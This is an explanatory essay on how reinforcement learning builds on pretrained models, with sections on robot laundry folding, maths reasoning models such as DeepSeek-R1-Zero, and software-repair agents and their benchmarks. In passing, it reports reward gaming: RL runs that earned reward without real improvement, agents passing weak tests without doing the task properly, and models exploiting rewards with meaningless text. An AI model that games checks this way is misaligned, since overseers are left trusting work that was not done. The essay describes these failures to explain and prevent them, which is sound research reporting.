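Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, had real robots practise with such materials. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built on Gemma 3, Google's small text-and-image model, and trained on tens of thousands of hours of robot demonstrations. To improve the model at a task, the team let it make several hundred attempts, while people recorded which ones succeeded and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. A second network learned from these recordings to estimate how far the robot was from finishing. The team used the estimates to label each action as better or worse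 than expected, retrained the model to imitate all the actions with their labels, and then prompted it to produce the better kind. This method is close to what Jang proposed in 2021.

Two rounds of 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts raised the number of items folded per hour by 50%, and the success rate passed 90% after the first round. If every attempt had taken the full 200 seconds allowed, the 600 attempts would have taken about 33 robot hours. After two rounds of 960 attempts at assembling cardboard boxes, the robot worked twice as fast and folded and labelled about 90% of boxes in time. For making espresso and folding a wider range of laundry, hourly output more than doubled and failures fell by about half. In a separate test, the starting policy often folded a shirt with the collar facing down. After 1,200 attempts without human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

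RL used a few hundred attempts at folding laundry, far fewer than QT-Opt's 608,000 attempts at picking things up, even though folding is much harder. But the comparison overstates what RL achieved, because demonstrations had already taught the model to fold, and RL made it faster and more reliable. Amin and colleagues did not train a version from scratch, and on this evidence it would probably never have folded a shirt. They also say that their method explores very little and relies on the starting policy already acting sensibly. People still had to judge every attempt and reset the scene afterwards. The results therefore support the third premise, that RL can select and strengthen what a model already does occasionally, but they don't show how quickly a robot could learn something that nobody has demonstrated.

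### How fine-tuning destroys a prior

A good starting policy can also get worse as soon as RL begins. Kernbach and colleagues saw this on two simulated walking tasks when they pretrained only the policy. During the first 200,000 steps of RL, the policy's score fell below that of the expert it had copied. The cause was the critic, the network that estimates future reward and is used to judge which actions are better than expected. Its weights were still random, so its early estimates were noise, and RL used them to update a competent policy. Pretraining the critic as well reduced the decline on some tasks.

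Training a critic on recordings causes a different problem. The recordings don't show the results of actions that nobody took, so the critic will overrate some of those actions. RL then favours the actions with the highest estimates, and therefore the overrated ones. Live practice eventually corrects the estimates, as it did for QT-Opt, but the policy may have lost much of its skill by then.

The usual protection is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which Amin and colleagues set out in its general form. Training maximises

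expected reward − β × D(π, π_ref)

where π is the new policy, π_ref is the starting policy, D measures how different they are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For one common choice of D, the best new policy is

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × exp(A(s, a) / β)

where A is the critic's estimate of how much better action a is than the policy's average in situation s. Suppose the starting policy gives 5% probability to a certain way of gripping a sleeve, and the critic rates it 2 points above all the others. With β = 1, its probability rises to 28%. With β = 0.5, it rises to 74%. A weak penalty lets the policy learn faster from a good critic, but if the critic is wrong about the sleeve, the policy will take up a bad grip just as fast.

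Other training settings can do similar harm. Hu and colleagues made each update a tenth of the usual size for training from scratch. They also removed the usual bonus for trying varied actions, because it pushed the policy away from what it knew, kept the critic's weights separate from the policy's, and trained only on new attempts by the current policy. Dropping any one of these four measures cut success at fetching to zero. Jump-Start RL started from the same SPOC model but did worse than that model on all four tasks, succeeding 21% of the time at finding objects and 3% at fetching. A developer who had tried only that method might have concluded that the pretrained model was a useless starting point.

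Researchers call the move from recordings to live practice offline-to-online RL, and they distinguish three regimes. If the pretrained policy is better than the behaviour in the recordings, training should keep it close to where it started. If it is worse, the recordings are more valuable and should stay in the training data, as HIL-SERL's demonstrations do. If the two are about equally good, either approach can work. Warm-Start RL (WSRL) suits cases where the policy is worth keeping. The policy first acts briefly with its weights fixed, and training then starts from these live attempts without the old recordings, so the critic is trained on data from the new conditions before it can do much damage to the policy. Physical Intelligence used a simpler method to stop small errors from building up, starting each new round from the original pretrained model and training it on all the data so far.

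Forgetting makes estimates based on a policy's initial pass rate too optimistic. A policy that succeeds 14% of the time should give RL plenty to learn from, but only if it maintains that rate through the first hundred updates.

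## Mathematics: rewarding correct answers

Mathematics problems with numerical answers are among the easiest RL environments to run. A short program compares the model's answer with the correct one, and nobody has to reset a scene between attempts. In outcome-based RL, the model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and the reward depends only on whether that answer is correct. Because these experiments are easy to run, researchers have been able to vary the problems, the rewards and the amount of pretraining separately, which shows the prior's contribution more clearly than experiments in robotics or games do.

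### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the best-known example, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek built from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The team skipped SFT because it suspected that human-written solutions would limit what the model tried. It prompted the model to reason before answering but did not tell it how to reason. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags.

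The main test was AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a competition for strong American high-school students. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's success rate in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written soon after the model's release, gives 71.0% instead of 77.9%.)

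The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. After 8,200 steps DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common over the run. "Wait" hardly appeared at first and became frequent only after step 8,000, so the longer limit may partly explain what looked like a sudden discovery.

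R1-Zero fits the third premise of the argument for faster agency, that RL needs comparatively little practice to strengthen what a model can already do. The base model solved about one AIME problem in six. If the pass rate had been the same on every training problem, 93% of groups of 16 attempts would have contained both a success and a failure. The RL run was also small compared with pretraining. Even at the maximum length, all 5.3 million attempts would have totaled about 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the pretraining data, although generating a token takes more computation than pretraining on one.

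The same method failed on weaker models. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, they began to repeat themselves. DeepSeek concluded that RL needs a large enough model. But DeepSeek also ran about 10,000 steps of RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, Alibaba's small model specialised in mathematics. That model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. The right pretraining data can apparently partly make up for a model's small size. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math before OpenAI's first reasoning model came out, so the base model could not have learned its reasoning from such models' output.

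For small models, imitating R1 worked better than RL. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of RL, but 72.6% after SFT on 800,000 examples produced with R1. Once one developer has obtained a skill through RL, others can copy it without repeating the search, so the skill can spread faster.

Some test problems may have been in the pretraining data. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with test questions, but concedes that its filter misses paraphrases. AIME 2025 is a cleaner test because it took place after R1's training. The final R1 model, trained with both SFT and RL, solved 75% of it, close to its 79.8% on the 2024 problems, so leaked problems can't explain most of R1's ability.

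The gains were uneven outside the training tasks. On a test of following formatting instructions, R1-Zero scored 46.6%, down from 58.6% for the base model.

### One problem and two million attempts

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how few problems RL needs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on a single problem. At each step, the model made eight attempts at each of 128 copies of that problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% when trained on 1,209 problems.

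Training on another problem, finding the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail, worked nearly as well. Before RL, the model could already do every step except the last, a cube root. It gave the listed answer of 12.8 in 6.3% of attempts and the more accurate 12.7 in 57.8%. The model had little mathematics left to learn from this problem, so RL must have strengthened something more general. Most of the other problems that Wang and colleagues tried raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more. The clearest exceptions were a problem with a wrong listed answer and one that was too hard for the model, which raised the score by 18 and 9 points. The model almost never earned a reward on either.

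Training on one problem still took many attempts. Each step used 1,024, and the best scores came after nearly 2,000 steps, or about 2 million attempts. A large part of the gain came much sooner. Trained on one number-theory problem, the model reached 64% on MATH500 after 20 steps, or about 20,000 attempts.

The model solved its single training problem almost every time before step 100, yet its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps. After step 100, most groups of attempts should have provided no training signal, because every attempt in them was correct. Wang and colleagues had included a bonus for varied output, which kept some attempts different from the rest. Without it, test scores improved little after step 150. Late in training, the model's reasoning on the training problem turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with correct steps, but its answers to test problems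 remained readable and accurate.

Some of the improvement came from fixing formatting errors. The untrained model sometimes repeated a word until it ran out of space and never gave a final answer. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain from the full set, and from many of the single problems, to fixing such failures, but the sail problem brought a clear improvement beyond that. Training on the sail problem also raised a larger Qwen mathematics model's average from 22.4% to 40.2%. It raised the average of a Llama model from Meta only from 17.5% to 19.0%, and training on all 1,209 problems raised it only to 19.8%. Meta had already fine-tuned that model to follow instructions, so it probably had fewer formatting errors left to fix.

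The gains carried over to other subjects. Training on a geometry problem improved scores in every branch of mathematics in MATH500, and raised the score on a set of easy science questions from 48.0% to 55.8%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improves results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects works better. Such transfer would let ability spread quickly, but all of these tests consist of self-contained questions, which are much more like one another than like booking a ticket or running an office.

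### Rewards that say nothing about correctness

Wang and colleagues also changed the listed answer to the sail problem and in one run removed the reward. The table gives the best score from each run.

| Rewarded answer | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| 12.8, as listed | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| 12.7, more exact | 73.4% | 17.9% |
| 4, wrong but sometimes given by the model | 57.0% | 9.2% |
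| 929725, wrong and practically never given | 64.4% | 9.6% |
| None, but with the bonus for varied output | 65.4% | 7.1% |

About three quarters of the gain on MATH500 appeared without any reward for correctness. Rewarding the wrong answer 4 was worse than giving no reward, because the model could learn to produce it. Rewarding 929725, also a wrong answer, had little effect because the model almost never produced it. On the harder AIME problems, the score barely moved without a reward but more than doubled when a roughly correct answer was rewarded.

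*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in training on a full set of problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 percentage points on MATH500 when rewarded for correct answers, 24.1 when rewarded for wrong answers, and 21.4 when rewards were random. The faulty rewards did little for Llama models or for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

Shao and colleagues traced this to the Qwen model's habit of writing computer code as part of its reasoning. The model doesn't run the code, but its answers are more accurate when it writes some, which it often does. RL raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to over 90%, even with random rewards. Random rewards can't favour correct answers, but GRPO's limit on the size of each update happens to favour whatever the model already does most often, so scores rise if that behaviour makes answers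 more accurate.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest another reason in *Reasoning or Memorization?* Qwen2.5-Math-7B had evidently seen many of the MATH500 test questions during pretraining. When given the first 60% of each question, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the Qwen model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

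A fast gain by a Qwen model on MATH500 is therefore weak evidence that RL can spread ability quickly. RL may have fixed the format, encouraged a good habit or helped the model recall answers. This weakens the evidence for new abilities from the one-problem experiments and from some of the very short training runs described earlier, which used Qwen models. R1's results are less affected because of its score on AIME 2025.

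### Checking and backtracking

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with about 3 billion parameters, on Countdown. In this game, players combine given numbers to reach a target, so memorised answers are of little use. After the same RL training, the Qwen model reached about 60% accuracy and the Llama model about 30%.

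Before any RL, Qwen already tended to check its results, abandon approaches that weren't working, set intermediate goals and work backwards from the target. Llama rarely did. The team then fine-tuned Llama on examples that displayed these habits, and after the same RL it matched or outperformed Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well if they showed the habits. Further pretraining Llama on mathematical text selected for the same habits also let it match Qwen after RL.

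The behaviours a model starts with therefore matter, as well as its starting pass rate. If a model already checks its work, RL can reinforce that behaviour, which may help on many tasks. A small amount of imitation could supply it, which lends some support to the argument that agency may arrive faster. Checking and changing course are also part of agency, though Countdown involves only a few numbers and no outside world that can change during an attempt.

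### Starting RL before pretraining ends

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much pretraining RL needs. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They trained each copy in three ways: with RL alone, with SFT on one worked solution per problem, and with SFT followed by RL. They continued every run until the model stopped improving.

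RL helped even a copy pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, 8% of the total. Its score on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, rose from about 2% to about 18%. After 10 billion tokens, or 20%, RL alone did as well as SFT followed by RL, even though it used no worked solutions. The copies without RL had eight worked examples in their prompts, which makes it less likely that RL only taught the format.

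The earliest results varied with the random seed. According to the project's web page, *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (2026), the team ran RL on the early copies with four seeds and reported the best one. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some runs hardly improved on the test, although their training rewards were similar to those of the successful runs. These models had learned to earn the reward in ways that did not help with new problems. The accompanying blog post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), reports that this instability disappeared after about 10 billion tokens. So a better prior can affect whether RL learns anything useful, as well as how soon it starts earning rewards.

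On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, RL improved every copy by 5 to 10 points but never matched SFT. To close this gap, Bansal and colleagues tried a model with four times as many parameters, which scored higher overall but gained no more from RL. They also added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining. This made the gain from RL much larger, and RL then matched SFT.

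This supports the second premise, that pretraining supplies much of what RL would otherwise have to learn, but it also limits where the premise applies. RL can start from a surprisingly weak model if the pretraining data covers the subject, and a larger general model can't replace that data. Mathematics has an enormous written record, but a field with few public records of its work might need new data before RL becomes quick there.

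The team also compared groups of 5 and 64 attempts per problem, and the final scores were similar. Larger groups needed fewer problems, but smaller ones used less computing early on, even for problems that the model solved at most 8 times in 64. All five attempts at such a problem often fail, but they take so little computing that training can move on to another problem.

SFT also lowered the model's average score on six tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while RL left it almost unchanged. If this holds for larger models, developers could train a model on one domain after another with less risk of losing earlier skills. The experiment used small models and pretraining data with an unusually high share of mathematics, so we can't infer from it where the same thresholds lie for frontier models.

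### Does RL add new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the main dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after RL on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL models were clearly better with one attempt, but with very many, sometimes hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model more reliable at solutions it could already find and narrows the range of solutions it tries, which researchers call sharpening.

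A high pass@k can overstate what a base model knows, because a lucky guess at a numerical answer also counts. A solution that turns up once in several hundred attempts also doesn't help someone who can't tell which attempt is right. Sharpening would support the speed argument at first, because it would mean that pretrained models contain many abilities that RL can make dependable with little practice. But progress would stop at the limits of what the base model could already do, and going further would require more pretraining.

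In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined where in a model's answers the gain from RL arises. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning, and its success rate on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model answer the problems again, but used the RL model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised the score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

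Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the RL model almost always did, raised its score to 13.2%. The RL model's later token choices contributed more. When the team kept the opening but used the base model's own preferred token wherever the two models disagreed, the score was only 14.7%. The benefit therefore came mainly from which tokens the RL model chose, not from choosing more decisively.

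These results explain how RL can achieve so much with so little information. But an average answer had about 6,200 tokens, so 4% still meant that the RL model made some 250 choices in each one. Each choice also affected everything the base model wrote afterwards, and answers became almost twice as long. The method had to run both models at every step, so it doesn't offer a low-compute replacement for RL.

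Zhang and colleagues also tested sharpening without RL, using a sampling method that makes the base model produce whole answers it already rates as probable more often. This raised the MATH500 score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL raised it to 84.4%. The sampling method gave no consistent gain on AIME. RL therefore did more than make probable answers more frequent, at least with the answer length that the team allowed.

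Other experiments suggest that RL can build new skills from old ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used RL on problems that combined two of them. The model learned to apply combinations it had not practised, including some with more than two operations. Fine-tuning on the same data did not produce this ability. Because the operations were invented, the model can't have memorised the combinations from the web.

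*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) ran RL for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The starting model's pass rate may not have been exactly zero, but if RL raises it from one in a million to one in two, users gain an ability they could not have obtained by sampling the starting model.

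Results from Bansal and colleagues may reconcile these findings. When they applied RL after SFT, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly, which is the pattern of sharpening. When they applied RL directly to the pretrained model, both rose. They think SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same problems, so it had little left to discover during RL.

This can't be the whole explanation. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained had no SFT, and it still lost much of its variety. Sixteen answers to a problem had about 3 different openings on average, compared with almost 16 before RL. With 256 attempts, the RL model solved 61.4% of the AIME problems, while the base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5%. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the number of attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, RL raised the success rate within 16 attempts from 30% to 40%. Yue and colleagues saw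 base models overtake RL models at much larger numbers of attempts, so tests with 16 or 32 can't reveal this.

The 2026 experiments settle part of the dispute. RL can raise a model's chance of success within a few dozen attempts as well as in a single attempt, and much of the improvement comes from a small share of the model's choices. Whether RL also narrows what the model can do depends on the earlier training and on how many attempts are counted. How far a long RL run can take a frontier model beyond its base model is still an open question. The experiments on combining skills matter most for agency, because a long task is a combination of shorter ones. They suggest that RL could extend a model's abilities without a new round of pretraining if the model already has the component skills.

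### Reasoning from reward alone

If pretraining influences RL this strongly, it could also hold RL back. In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-Based Pretraining*, Seungwook Han, Jyothish Pari and colleagues argue that predicting the next token rewards a model for memorising surface patterns, which ties its reasoning to familiar material. They want models to learn reasoning through rewards first and acquire knowledge separately.

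Their first evidence comes from two obscure programming languages. The prompt gave the complete rules and examples, and the tasks were easy for models in Python. Average accuracy was about 12% in one language and 29% in the other. OpenAI's o1, the only model in the test with extensive RL training for reasoning, printed two-letter words in the first language about two thirds of the time, while no other model exceeded 13%. Although o1 sorted a five-element list in only 1% of trials, its relative success suggests that RL improves transfer even after ordinary pretraining, which partly weakens the case for starting over.

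In a second experiment, Han and colleagues made the comparison that the AlphaGo Zero tests had left open. They trained two kinds of agent on a small Go board, one starting from random play and the other imitating leading players before its RL. The agent that started from random play won 66% of games when a mild penalty kept its opponent close to human play, and 92% when the penalty was stronger. Han and colleagues accept that the two could end up equally good without the penalty and with unlimited training, so the penalty seems to cause much of the imitation-trained agent's disadvantage. They argue that language models still need such a penalty, because without it they would learn to exploit the reward with meaningless text.

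The third test used a Qwen model and questions about which vectors are at right angles. RL alone raised accuracy on new questions from 89% to 93%. SFT followed by RL reached 100% on the training questions but only 80% on new ones, because the model had learned to answer without working through the problem. Both versions started from the same pretrained model, so the result is evidence against SFT on answers without worked steps, not against pretraining.

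Nobody in this work has used reward to train a language model to reason starting from random weights. Han and colleagues say that searching among some 40,000 possible tokens would be infeasible, and propose starting with artificial tasks that use few tokens, then gradually adding more. They also acknowledge that the skills might not transfer to language and that the training could be very expensive. Their experiments don't suggest that starting without a prior would be faster. The results of Bansal and colleagues suggest a less drastic option, which is to start RL early in pretraining instead of replacing pretraining with it.

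### Mathematical ability in late 2026

School competitions no longer show much about the best models. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems run by the research group Epoch AI, the top score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (QbitAI, September 2026). In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, October 2026). According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), the model had been given about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

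We can't tell how much of this progress comes from RL. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek kept the base model fixed and changed only the training that followed, but no comparable experiment separates the effects of RL in the 2026 systems from those of better pretraining, larger models and more computing per problem. RL has probably contributed a good deal, and it may now work in parts of mathematics where it couldn't be used in 2025. DeepSeek left proofs out of its RL training because it was hard to check whether they were correct. The Xena Project (November 2026) found that about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with proof code that a computer can check, and such checks could also serve as a reward.

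## Software: from single answers to long chains of action

A mathematics model writes one answer and receives a score. A model that repairs software has to find the faulty file among thousands, change it, run the program, read the errors and try again, so one attempt can contain a hundred actions. Software repair therefore tests whether RL after pretraining produces agency as well as better answers. It is also a convenient test because other programs can check much of the result.

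### Acting, reading the reply and acting again

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem for agents that work in a terminal, the text window programmers use to control a computer. (This is Yihang Yao, not the Shunyu Yao who wrote *The Second Half*.) The situation s consists of the instruction, every command the model has issued so far and all the text the computer has sent back. An action a is the model's whole next turn, usually some reasoning followed by a command.

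An agent's chances on long tasks are better than the ticket arithmetic suggests, because the computer's replies can help it correct mistakes. The pretrained ticket program, which couldn't undo its mistakes, succeeded in 11% of its attempts. If error messages let it detect and fix half of them, it would get 90% of its clicks right instead of 80%, and its success rate would rise to 35%. Over a hundred clicks, the success rate would still be only about one in 38,000, so an agent on a long task has to correct nearly all of its mistakes.

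The reward usually comes from software tests, short programs that run the code and check its behaviour. As in the ticket example, the whole attempt gets one score, so the longer the attempt, the harder it is to tell the decisive action from the mistakes.

Even in software, it is hard to know which intermediate steps deserve credit. Yao and colleagues tried adding rewards for single turns. Their results improved when they subtracted a little from the advantage each time the agent repeated an earlier command and got nearly the same reply. Agents that checked their work before finishing succeeded more often, but rewarding them for checking brought no improvement.

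### One environment, from complaint to score

Suppose a calendar library crashes when someone adds a year to 29 February. An environment built around this invented bug would work as follows.

1. The task statement is the complaint a user posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults.
2. The agent gets a sandbox, an isolated computer that holds the library as it was just before its maintainers fixed the bug.
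3. The agent searches the files, reproduces the crash, edits the code and runs it again, until it declares the job done or runs out of turns.
4. The environment then runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some of them failed before the maintainers' fix and must now pass. Others passed before and must still pass.
5. The reward is 1 if every test comes out right and 0 otherwise.

The history of an ordinary software project contains problems, correct solutions and tests, so developers can make thousands of reinforcement learning environments from public code. Developers of browser agents have to clone whole websites to make similar environments.

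Building a training environment is easier than making sure it works properly. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes the checks behind a set of 100 tasks by practising engineers. The engineer's own solution must get full marks, while unchanged code and changes that do nothing must get zero. Nearly half of the tasks also come with alternative, lazy and deliberately misleading solutions that the grader must classify correctly. Most training environments are not checked this carefully. Yao and colleagues reviewed TMax, a public collection of about 15,000 terminal environments, and found at least one fault in more than 60% of them. Some had instructions that did not match the tests, and others had weak tests, which RL can teach an agent to pass without doing the task properly.

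### SWE-bench and its successors

In October 2023, researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real GitHub issues. The best model in their first tests, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved about 2%. A search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model had to write its whole correction in one answer, without taking any actions first.

In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench issues that people had checked. Eighteen months later it dropped the benchmark, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a different one. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected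 correct solutions. If an agent can pass those tests only by luck or by having seen the solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, so the best score had little room left to rise. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and answers in training.

The recommended replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, lasted less than five months before OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated in July that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published leaderboard should include audit results, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

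Newer benchmarks leave more room for improvement. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the median request is 148 words long and the median solution changes 471 lines. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, which is not a significant difference, and Claude Fable 5.1 came third with 46.5%. These scores include partial credit, and Pigott chose the tasks because current models did poorly on them. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code licensed from companies, which models can't have been trained on. Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%, but the benchmark has only ten tasks.

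The rise in scores from 2% to 80.9% slightly overstates the progress, because some of the rise came from leaked answers and a cleaner selection of tasks. But most of it reflected real improvement, and it took under two and a half years.

### Base model, training and harness

The program around the model, called the harness, passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the output and controls what the model sees. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much the harness, the base model and RL each added to the best SWE-bench scores, but smaller experiments change one of them at a time.

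The clearest test of the harness came from SWE-agent, a 2024 Princeton project. With the same weights, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.3% of SWE-bench issues when it had to answer in one go and 12.5% when SWE-agent let it search, edit and run code. Harnesses still matter. Epoch AI warns alongside its *SWE-bench Verified* results that it substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026.

The best evidence on training comes from *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), an open project that built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Its supervised fine-tuning used recorded attempts by GLM-4.7, a stronger Chinese model.

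| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harness: GPT-4 Turbo, from one answer to acting | 1.3% | 12.5% |
| Larger base model: Qwen3 with 8 billion, then 32 billion parameters | 13.2% | 29.1% |
| SFT on 100,000 attempts, 32 billion parameters | 29.1% | 54.0% |
| RL alone, 32 billion parameters (two other teams' models) | 29.1% | 39.4% and 42.2% |
| RL after SFT, 8 billion parameters | 23.7% | 35.7% |
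| RL alone, 8 billion parameters | 5.3% | 1.0% |

The first row is for the original SWE-bench, the next three are for SWE-bench Verified, and the last two are for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so the scores aren't all directly comparable. The small Qwen3 model appears twice, scoring 13.2% in its best harness and 5.3% in the one Raoof and colleagues used for RL. The harness probably explains most of that difference.

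The last two rows show the same pattern as Minecraft and the robots' fetching task. RL didn't help a model that almost never succeeded without a moderate amount of imitation first. The larger model succeeded often enough to improve through RL alone. SFT looks stronger than RL in the table, but it uses recorded attempts by GLM-4.7, which has already been trained extensively and may pass on skills it learned through RL. DeepSeek's small models likewise gained more from imitating R1 than from RL.

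With RL, the small model also needed less SFT data to reach a similar average score. It averaged 27.9% over seven benchmarks after SFT on 10,000 attempts and RL on 5,000 tasks, compared with 27.4% after SFT alone on 100,000 attempts. SFT alone still gave a better result on SWE-bench Verified, at 38.9% against 31.9%.

### How much training this takes

The RL run that produced the small model's 35.7% took about 46 hours on 24 A100 chips, or 1,100 chip-hours. At full theoretical speed, the chips would have done about 1.2 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations in that time. Pretraining a model of this size on Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²⁴, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. RL therefore took less than a thousandth of the computation of pretraining.

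Frontier developers want to spend far more than that on RL, and Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, estimated how many tasks they would need. The three founded Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, so they have a commercial interest in the answer being large. They start from DeepSeek-R1, which they say trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need

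600,000 × 5 minutes = 50,000 hours ≈ 5.7 years

of work without sleep. They put R1's RL at 6 × 10²³ operations and the pretraining of a frontier model at about 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times as much. If the number of tasks grows in proportion, matching pretraining takes about 6,000 years of human task time, which they round to 10,000.

Some of the inputs are doubtful. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, so it could have seen at most 333,000 different questions. DeepSeek later collected 600,000 worked reasoning examples for SFT, and the figure of 600,000 questions may come from there. Five minutes is also short for a competition problem, since AIME contestants get 12 minutes for each. At 12 minutes each, 333,000 problems would take 7.6 years, so the two errors nearly cancel. The estimates also count 24 hours of work a day. In working years of 2,000 hours, 6,000 years becomes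 about 26,000. This weakens Barnett and colleagues' comparison with Windows Server 2008 and the game GTA V, which each took people roughly 10,000 years to make.

A separate calculation for software gives a similar order of magnitude. Ord guessed that o3 used about a million tokens on a 1.5-hour task. A year of such tasks, with 16 attempts at each, comes to 93 billion tokens. A model like DeepSeek's, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, needs about 3 × 10¹¹ operations to generate a token and train on it. One year of task time therefore takes 2.8 × 10²² operations, and matching the compute used in pretraining would take about 21,000 years of task time.

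Barnett and colleagues assume that developers will reuse each task about as often as DeepSeek did, and they admit that nobody has much data on this. If developers could use each task four times, the 21,000 years would fall to about 5,000. Wang and colleagues kept improving a mathematics model for more than a thousand steps on a single problem, so developers might be able to reuse tasks many times.

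The larger uncertainty is whether RL needs to match the scale of pretraining. The figure describes how to spend a budget, and agents became useful at software with much less. Barnett and colleagues hope that RL at this scale would give models broader skills. They think that today's RL teaches skills that fail outside the training tasks, and that training on thousands of varied environments would produce a model that picks up new tasks quickly, as GPT-3 did after pretraining on varied text.

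To get enough tasks, Barnett and colleagues propose replication training, in which an agent receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new one that behaves identically. The original program serves as the answer key, and the internet has a huge supply of them, from small encryption tools to websites and games. Writing good tests would still take considerable engineering effort, and few programmers make exact copies in their daily work. Barnett and colleagues also doubt that this would teach management or planning outside software. If they are right that training on a broad range of tasks generalizes, RL would become cheaper in all domains at once. Otherwise, each field would need its own supply of tasks, and few fields have answer keys available online.

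### Transfer from one software task to another

The two models in the table that had RL alone suggest that gains from narrow training carry over only weakly to other tasks. RL raised their SWE-bench scores by 10 and 13 points, but their average over seven agent benchmarks, which also cover finance, medicine and general research, rose only from 22.8% to about 27%. One model's score on Terminal-Bench, a set of varied terminal tasks, fell from 7.5% to 4.9%.

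But Raoof and colleagues also found transfer where one might not expect it. They ran RL on the same 8-billion-parameter model with eight sources of tasks. The best source for SWE-bench was a set of programming puzzles, each solved by a single function of about 20 lines, with no project to search or other files to edit. It raised the score from 23.7% to 35.7%. Training on SWE-smith, whose bugs in real projects are much more like the test, raised it only to 24.3%. The model had already imitated attempts at SWE-smith tasks, so there may have been less left to learn from them. The puzzles were also moderately difficult and ran reliably. During RL on them, the model stopped looping through thinking and searching and learned to explore, make a change and submit it, which is also a good routine for repairing a large project.

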